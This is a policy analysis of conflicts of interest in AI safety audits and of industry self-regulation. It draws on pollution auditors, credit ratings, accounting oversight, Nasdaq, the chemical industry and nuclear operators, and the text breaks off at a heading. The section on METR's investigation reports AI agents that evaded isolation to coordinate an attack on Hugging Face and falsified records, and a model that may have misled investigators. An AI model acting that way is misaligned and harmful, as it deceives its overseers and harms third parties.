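Few regulators catch that many false reports. If leaks and accidents expose 5 percent of them, a false report costs the firm $2.5 million on average, and a firm that cares only about money will lie.

Random assignment reduces the added risk from 60 points to, say, 10, because the developer can't fire a verifier that a public agency picked by lot, although it might still lobby for a replacement. With pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund that pays every verifier a set rate. A developer would then no longer control the $20 million and could offer only side work, worth perhaps $5 million. A generous set rate would also make the license more valuable, say $60 million. If a second team repeats one assessment in five and catches nine in ten of the false reports it checks, the chance of discovery rises from 5 percent to about 22 percent.

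| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest bad report | Value of license | Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 60% × $20m = $12m | $50m | 24% | 5% |
| Add random assignment | 10% × $20m = $2m | $50m | 4% | 5% |
| Add pooled fees | 10% × $5m = $0.5m | $60m | about 1% | 5% |
| Add repeat checks | $0.5m | $60m | about 1% | about 22% |

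Repeat checks alone would fall just short, since they give a 22 percent chance of discovery and 24 percent is needed. Assignment and pooled fees also need the checks, because without them a firm could collect its fee and do no work. If skipping the tests saves $4 million and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the firm's expected loss is only $3 million. At 22 percent, it is about $13 million. A developer's bribe would have to exceed that amount.

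Frontier AI could easily be worse than the first row. If the developer is the firm's only client, the license is worth no more than that client's $20 million, and honesty pays only if the chance of discovery is above 60 percent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these reforms comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court in 1996 ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. A plant could keep the same audit firm for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings, because plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

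Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

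The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. An auditor making up a number would choose that range because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good.

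Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by around 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

The plants then cut their emissions by 28 percent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, and had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten the year before. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account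 for part of it, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate.

Because the new rules came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the other parts would work alone. A central fund, for example, wouldn't stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor.

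The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but did not implement them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

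The average rise was modest, at about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. It appeared only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had been making its ratings more accurate after being too harsh in general, the other bonds' ratings would have risen too.

Long relationships seem to have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011) found in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* that companies that had been with a rating agency for longer got better ratings but didn't default less often. Investors partly recognized this and paid less for those companies' bonds.

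Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp explained in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) how ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 70, and three honest evaluators each make random errors of about 5 points. If the developer sees all three scores and publishes only the highest, the published score will average about 74. If the errors were only about 1 point, it would average less than 71. Ratings shopping therefore inflates scores most when the product is hard to measure, as frontier models are.

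Under the FRONTIER Act, the government and the developer would receive reports at the same time, making a finished assessment hard to suppress. The developer could still interview several verifiers and hire the one whose methods suited its models.

More competition can make this worse. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that when a third agency, Fitch, won a larger share of the ratings market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. This counts against the claim that competing verifiers will push each other to improve.

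Charging a rating's readers instead of the developer doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules let some investors hold risky bonds more cheaply if the rating is good, so those investors want inflated ratings too. If a law allowed banks to buy only AI models with a good safety rating, the banks might also want lenient raters.

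### When reputation keeps raters honest

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that a rating is worth buying only if people believe it, so a rater with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk all their fees to please one. In the worked example, if exposure also cost the firm $70 million of other business, the total penalty would be $120 million, and a 10 percent chance of discovery would make honesty more profitable.

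The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes that issuer-pays gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 crisis, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. That shows the agencies could rank securities by risk, but their ratings could still be far too high overall. If top-rated securities default 10 percent of the time and middling ones 40 percent, the ranking is correct, but an investor who expected almost no defaults among the top-rated ones still loses a lot of money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. A verifier that decides whether a developer's safeguards are adequate has to judge how safe they are in absolute terms, as well as how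 they rank against others.

Reputation works best as a check on raters when they have many small clients and their mistakes soon become obvious. Rating ordinary corporate bonds comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since many companies issue bonds and some default every year. Mortgage securities were newer, and a handful of banks brought the rating agencies much of the business. Assessors of frontier AI have even fewer clients, and catastrophes are too rare to expose most bad assessments.

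A rater also has a reputation among its clients. Duflo and colleagues note that an auditor known for leniency will attract more plants, so a lenient report can win an auditor more clients while damaging its reputation with readers.

### How company auditors lost control of their own oversight

The threat to Arthur Andersen's reputation, and so to its survival, was not enough to make it a reliable auditor of Enron. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, and one recorded that its fees might reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, which went bankrupt that December. Andersen, which had about 85,000 employees worldwide, collapsed within a year.

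The accounting profession then largely policed itself. Its association wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms inspected one another. Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen and found its quality controls adequate, a result Andersen announced a month after Enron's bankruptcy. The profession also funded the separate board that oversaw it, and in 2000 it had refused to pay for the board's special reviews of whether firms were independent of their clients.

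The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved these jobs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and compulsory fees fund it. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine or bar auditors. The act also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

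Congress still lets the company choose and pay its auditor. Duflo and colleagues report that three former SEC chairmen favored making companies change audit firms periodically, but the act requires only a periodic change of the partner in charge. In terms of the example, Congress mostly raised the chance of discovery.

Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) seem to have improved audits. Some countries let PCAOB inspectors examine local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, while others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) and found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. In 2023 the board still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it inspected, although it deliberately picks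 risky ones.

Inspections also have to be a surprise. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, learned from current and former PCAOB employees which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and revised some of its paperwork. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer or verifier learning which assessments the government planned to repeat.

### The plan to assign rating agencies

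Congress came close to adopting random assignment in 2010. Senator Al Franken proposed that a board set up by the SEC choose which agency gave a complex security its first rating. The issuer would still pay for that rating and could buy others. The Senate approved the proposal by 64 votes to 35 in May.

Opponents argued that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that weak agencies would get work without having to earn it. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the plan instead, and left the SEC to decide whether such a system was needed. In December 2012 the SEC's staff described several options, recommended none, and suggested a public discussion, which took place the next year. The SEC never set up an assignment system.

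The objection about weak agencies was fair, but the board could have given more work to agencies with better records, much as Gujarat paid more for accurate audits. The worry about endorsement applies less to AI verifiers, because the government would already be licensing them under the FRONTIER Act. Delay was probably the larger problem. By 2012 the crisis had receded, and the agencies and issuers still cared much more about the details than the public did.

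### What the AI rules forbid

Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act ban financial interests and result-based fees, which stops a compliance auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a clean report. The bans don't address the $12 million in the example, because the auditor would lose that money in future contracts, after being paid in full for the current one.

The U.S. House text also requires the auditor to list the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how it managed those conflicts. The text doesn't expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, which Sarbanes-Oxley mostly forbids company auditors from doing. A court might decide that a large consulting contract is a "financial interest", a term the bill doesn't define.

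The Commerce Department could use its conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. But there are so few very large developers that a low cap might leave no verifier able to stay in business.

An AI evaluator that accepts no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. A pollution auditor can measure emissions at the chimney, but AI developers decide which models outsiders see, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

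### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, a safety nonprofit, doesn't take payment from the companies it assesses. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work in its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was unflattering to OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the records the investigators examined.

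OpenAI deserves credit for some of this. It first invited the investigators for two days, then invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. It also increased the number of agent records from about 285 to about 1,300, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

But OpenAI also controlled the terms:

- **Scope.** It set the dates, which left out earlier misbehavior in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. How the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked were not among them.
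- **Evidence.** The investigators couldn't test the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. With so much to read, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other 5 percent, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information. METR said that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.
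- **Money.** METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to do the analysis.

METR wrote that it was aware its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. This is the issuer-pays problem, except that the evaluator depends on the developer for access rather than fees. The report's damaging findings show that an evaluator can resist this pressure, but readers can't tell what a less dependent evaluator would have added.

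Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful with outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that a bug in its public website could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. Some of that data came from sensitive models, and METR had put it in the database by mistake. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it.

According to The Decoder, METR had already called for companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the work. A law could give investigators the right to choose the dates and questions, and could limit the company to redactions it can justify, as the FRONTIER Act does for some published reports.

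### The October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Its security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*).

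OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote in a post that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI dismissed Wang over access to an executive's email. Wang said that this access had once been part of the job and that the IT department had failed to remove it. METR declined to comment, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

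OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages look bad, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. Either way, the remaining staff have a new reason to say less to evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them which records exist and which results look strange. California's whistleblower law wouldn't help much, because it protects reports to government and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.

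Written rules on what staff may share would protect the company as well as its employees. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it gave METR "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Anthropic's staff are supposed to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model design. The exception is understandable, but model design is what worried OpenAI's fired researchers, because some new designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI has also run a pilot with METR and Redwood researchers inside the company, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

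### Standards for an AI audit

The FRONTIER Act would require compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted" approaches and methods, but frontier AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB's auditing standards. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for licensed verifiers' assessments, but the bill doesn't require it to do the same for compliance auditors. If the planned Standards Authority certifies auditors, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will have a say in who is qualified to audit them.

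International standards address part of the problem. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organizations against that standard. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for assessing risk, but it is little evidence of whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen.

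In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious scheme that would grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest level resembles the limited outside testing that developers already arrange, and the highest would be strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. The scale would be useful even before any audit reached the highest level, because developers could no longer use the same word for a two-day visit and a six-month investigation.

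Standards would also make repeat checks possible. In Gujarat a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. An AI evaluator would have to keep the exact version of the model, the prompts and the raw results so that another team could rerun the tests. Rerunning them would catch invented results and careless work. It would be less useful for judging whether a safeguard is good enough, because two honest teams may disagree about that. Copying Gujarat's accuracy bonus would therefore be risky, because an evaluator who noticed a danger that the second team missed could lose money for reporting it.

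## Whether industry bodies discipline their own members

An honest audit changes little if nobody punishes the company that fails it. A standards body for frontier AI would have to punish its own members, who would probably help fund it and hold some of its board seats. Bodies in other industries have faced the same conflict of interest for decades, and most have disciplined their members less than the public would want.

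### Why a members' body prefers light enforcement

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modeled a body that polices fraud among its members, such as an association of brokers. The body decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, aiming to make its members as well off as possible. In the model, it investigates less often than customers would choose because light enforcement is profitable for its members, even though honest brokers gain from customers' trust.

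A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an account is worth $2,700 to a customer before paying the broker, and the broker could steal $300 from it. An inspector who catches the theft takes away both the $300 and the broker's profit on the account. If *p* is the chance of an inspection and *π* is the broker's profit, an honest broker earns *π* and a thief can expect (1 − *p*)(*π* + 300). Honesty pays when

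*π* ≥ 300 × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

A sensible customer won't hire the cheapest broker, who earns almost nothing from the account and so has almost nothing to lose by stealing. The customer pays enough to keep the broker honest, which requires a higher fee when inspections are rare.

| Share of accounts inspected | Profit needed to keep a broker honest | Value left for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $0 |
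| 30% | $700 | $2,000 |
| 50% | $300 | $2,400 |

The body would choose an inspection rate of 10 percent. At that rate, brokers take the whole value of the account, and if inspections were any rarer, nobody would open an account.

Suppose the government could take over and inspect half of all accounts, at an extra cost to the public of $400 per account. Customers would gain more than $400 from the takeover if brokers were making over $700, which happens when the body inspects fewer than 30 percent of accounts. The body therefore inspects exactly 30 percent. DeMarzo and colleagues reached the same general result, that the threat of government enforcement makes the body enforce just enough to keep the government from stepping in. If the threat disappears, the body goes back to inspecting 10 percent.

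The quality of the government's staff matters even if the government never takes over inspections. If the agency had so few experts that a takeover would cost $1,000 per account, the body could prevent one by inspecting only 19 percent of accounts. At $2,400 per account, the threat of a takeover would have no effect. The laboratory experiment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* supported the model's predictions, including that government oversight can remove most of the body's market power even when the government inspects less efficiently.

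Companies' motives in AI look similar. The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, writes that companies adopt voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". Gavoor adds that the threat of regulation falls when self-regulation is genuinely effective. Under the model, the body will stop improving once the government loses interest, which may happen well before self-regulation is effective.

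Frontier AI also lacks one protection that the model of brokers includes. Brokers' customers stay away if inspections become too rare, so the body can't let the inspection rate fall below 10 percent. People who might die in an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help can't put pressure on developers by withholding their business. For risks of that kind, little except the government's threat would keep inspections going.

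A private body can even leave customers worse off than they would be without it. In a later paper by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), customers can also control cheating by penalizing anyone whose results look suspicious. Investigations by an industry body can displace those penalties. For example, a bank that used to send AI developers its own list of security questions might accept a certificate from the Standards Authority instead.

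### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

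The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could choose how much and what kind, so a company might have complied by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

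*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether an industry body could regulate its members without penalizing them. The study followed 3,606 plants through 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that federal law had required from larger plants since 1987. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, both members and non-members. The study weighted releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business.

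Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members. After the program began, members reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox think membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders.

It is less certain that members improved more slowly than non-members than that the program brought no benefit. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully, which could make their improvement look slower than it was. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the program doesn't seem to have caused its members' reductions.

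In later studies, published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had roughly 70 percent fewer accidents. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If AI companies behave similarly, an industry body should be good at preventing the theft of model weights, which hurts the owner, and worse at reducing dangers that fall mainly on people outside the company.

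The chemical association eventually changed the program. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King writes that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the reforms. King thinks effective programs need impartial checks on compliance and pressure from government or campaign groups, and Responsible Care had little of either for more than a decade after it began.

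### When companies keep their promises

Some companies keep promises to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when this is likely, using data on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They compared how much compliance improved at plants that had committed to self-regulation.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor legal compliance record were also significantly less likely to keep them, so self-regulation was least effective for the companies that most needed to improve.

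In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, an industry body acts only under threat. The model concerns how strict the body will be, while Short and Toffel studied whether individual plants kept their promises, so their finding about threats need not conflict with it. A manager who makes a promise only to escape a penalty has little reason to keep it once the threat passes. Regular inspections maintain the pressure to comply, whatever the reason for the promise.

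This is a bad sign for the White House accord, because the six companies signed it under some pressure from the administration and no government inspector regularly visits them to check whether they follow it.

### Nasdaq's missing eighths

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became part of FINRA in 2007, could discipline its members by fining or expelling them. The SEC supervised it from 1939. The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where its members traded.

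Nasdaq dealers quoted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz, two finance professors, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks from 1991 and found that in 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛. The difference was therefore at least 25 cents, when competition might have cut it to 12.5. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would have paid up to $125 too much. Dealers in similar stocks on the New York Stock Exchange routinely used odd eighths.

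Newspapers reported the findings in late May 1994. Almost at once, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, and the difference between their buying and selling prices fell by nearly half.

The Justice Department investigated and settled with 24 dealers in July 1996. The next month, the SEC censured the NASD, finding that it had known of evidence of the pricing convention since 1990 and had failed to investigate it properly. Over the same years, the NASD had energetically pursued traders who used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders in ways that cost dealers money, so it could evidently enforce rules when its most powerful members wanted it to. In its settlement with the SEC, the NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on policing the market.

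The Nasdaq case suggests that a federal supervisor is not enough. The SEC could have ordered an inquiry at any time, but two professors noticed the problem first. They could do so because Nasdaq's price quotes were available to researchers. Similarly, King and Lenox could study chemical plants because the law required the plants to report their pollution. Outsiders have no comparable record of what AI models do inside the companies that build them.

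### FINRA's repeat offenders

FINRA disciplines its members much more than the chemical association did. In 2016 it barred 517 people from the industry, suspended another 727 and expelled 24 firms. But many people with bad records still work in the industry.

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the public records of about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms more than 15 percent did. More than a third of the advisers with a record had more than one offense, and an adviser with a past offense was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did were working for another firm in the industry within a year.

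Some of these records may not reflect wrongdoing, because Egan and colleagues counted settlements of customers' complaints, and a firm may sometimes settle just to avoid legal costs. But the median settlement was $40,000, which is a lot to pay over a baseless complaint, and misconduct wouldn't predict more misconduct so strongly if most of the records didn't reflect real wrongdoing.

FINRA deserves credit for publishing the records that made the study possible, but it responded slowly. The study first circulated in 2016, and Rule 4111, on firms with long records of misconduct, took effect in 2022.

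Expulsion would be much harder for an AI body to use than for FINRA, which can lose one of its thousands of members without much trouble. If five developers each paid a fifth of an AI body's costs, expelling one would cut its income by 20 percent. If the law made membership a condition of doing business, millions of people might lose a product they use at work. A levy on computing power would reduce the loss of income, but the potential harm to users would probably make the body prefer small penalties even for serious offenses.

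### Who failed in the financial crises

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulation can't be the main form of AI oversight. He accepts that an industry body could be part of the system but never all of it. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that it can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework".

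From 2004, the SEC ran a program that let the five largest American investment banks volunteer for closer supervision of their finances. By late September 2008, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to rivals under pressure, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program that month and said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

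Direct regulators also failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, oversaw Washington Mutual, whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. The Federal Reserve had the power to ban abusive mortgage lending from 1994 but hardly used it until 2008. According to a July 2026 article on Oxford Law Blogs, financial regulators before the crisis often lost the same struggles that governments now have with technology companies. The Cato Institute blames decades of financial regulation for hiding risks and encouraging taxpayer bailouts.

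The reply is correct but supports self-regulation less than it might seem. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could often choose a different regulator by changing its type of charter. Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, moved to the agency in 2007. The agency thus had some of the same incentives as a private verifier whose clients can leave. Its government status didn't protect the public from those incentives, and a private body would have them too. Congress could at least abolish the agency, which it did in 2010.

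Saule Omarova, a law professor, took a very different lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* argues for making the financial industry responsible for preventing crises. She thought financial firms lacked strong enough reasons to police one another, so the law would have to supply them. A "community of fate" is a group of companies that rise and fall together, and the best example is the nuclear power industry.

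### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams from INPO, including staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch its crews work and rate it on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. INPO's president has traditionally presented the results to the companies' chief executives at a closed meeting, where those whose plants rated poorly have to face the others.

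In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, but INPO is still the strongest case for self-regulation of a dangerous industry.

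Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant. The companies also shared financial liability under the Price-Anderson Act. If damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other plants must contribute, now more than $150 million for each reactor.

The companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The prospect of higher premiums might influence managers who don't care about the embarrassment of a poor rating.

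INPO also had a strong public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the 1980s INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote bluntly to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

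INPO kept its ratings confidential. This let plant workers speak frankly to visitors from other companies without their comments appearing in the press, and let executives admit problems without giving evidence to opponents of nuclear power.

The system still had serious lapses. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage earlier.

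### Whether AI has the same conditions

AI companies' fates are somewhat tied together, though less closely than those of nuclear operators. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for voluntary measures to slow development, partly because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations police their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, a description that now fits frontier AI.

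So far, though, the punishment for an AI failure has mostly fallen on the company responsible. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and in June the Commerce Department took only Anthropic's models offline. Rivals may even gain customers as a result. A much worse accident could lead to rules that hurt every developer, but each company can still hope that the others will pay to prevent it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

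No mutual insurer links the developers' costs to their safety ratings. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they don't know how to price the risk. Congress could create such a link by copying the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents. If each of five developers had to pay up to $2 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them, they would have a strong reason to inspect one another. The fund would hold at most $10 billion, compared with the roughly $16 billion available after a nuclear accident. A large AI disaster could cost far more, but even a fund too small to compensate the victims could improve the companies' behavior.

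Frontier AI also lacks a public regulator like the NRC. INPO could send its findings to an agency that had a legal duty to read them, and the NRC keeps an inspector at each plant. CAISI can't even require access to unreleased models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the administration's June restrictions as ending in informal negotiations. A private body can't easily threaten a member with a power that depends on the president's discretion.

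Nuclear operators had another advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most were utilities with local monopolies, so a company in Ohio could explain a safety fix to one in Georgia without helping a competitor. AI companies sell to the same customers, and a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it a better product. Every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, according to Lawfare, and members share information about threats. This is useful, but it reveals much less than letting a competitor's engineers spend two weeks watching a company's staff train a model.

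Developers could easily adopt confidential ratings like INPO's, but doing so would be risky without the other conditions. INPO relied on secrecy, whereas the state laws and the EU code rely on disclosure. A group connected to the consumer organization Public Citizen challenged that secrecy by suing for copies of INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports secret, partly because INPO might otherwise stop providing them voluntarily.

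INPO's secrecy is tolerable because the NRC also inspects the plants and publishes most of its findings, so people living near a reactor can learn a good deal about it without seeing INPO's rating. An AI body could reasonably keep its staff interviews and detailed ratings private if a government inspector published a separate account of each developer's incidents and failed tests. Without such an account, outsiders would know less about frontier developers than they knew about chemical plants in 1990, when anyone could look up how much toxic material a factory had reported releasing.

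## Whether a body with few members would shut out competitors

A standards body that is lenient with its own members could still be strict with other companies. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy supports a FINRA-style body for AI, but points out in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, while an AI version could start with a handful of labs.

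### Votes and money in a small club

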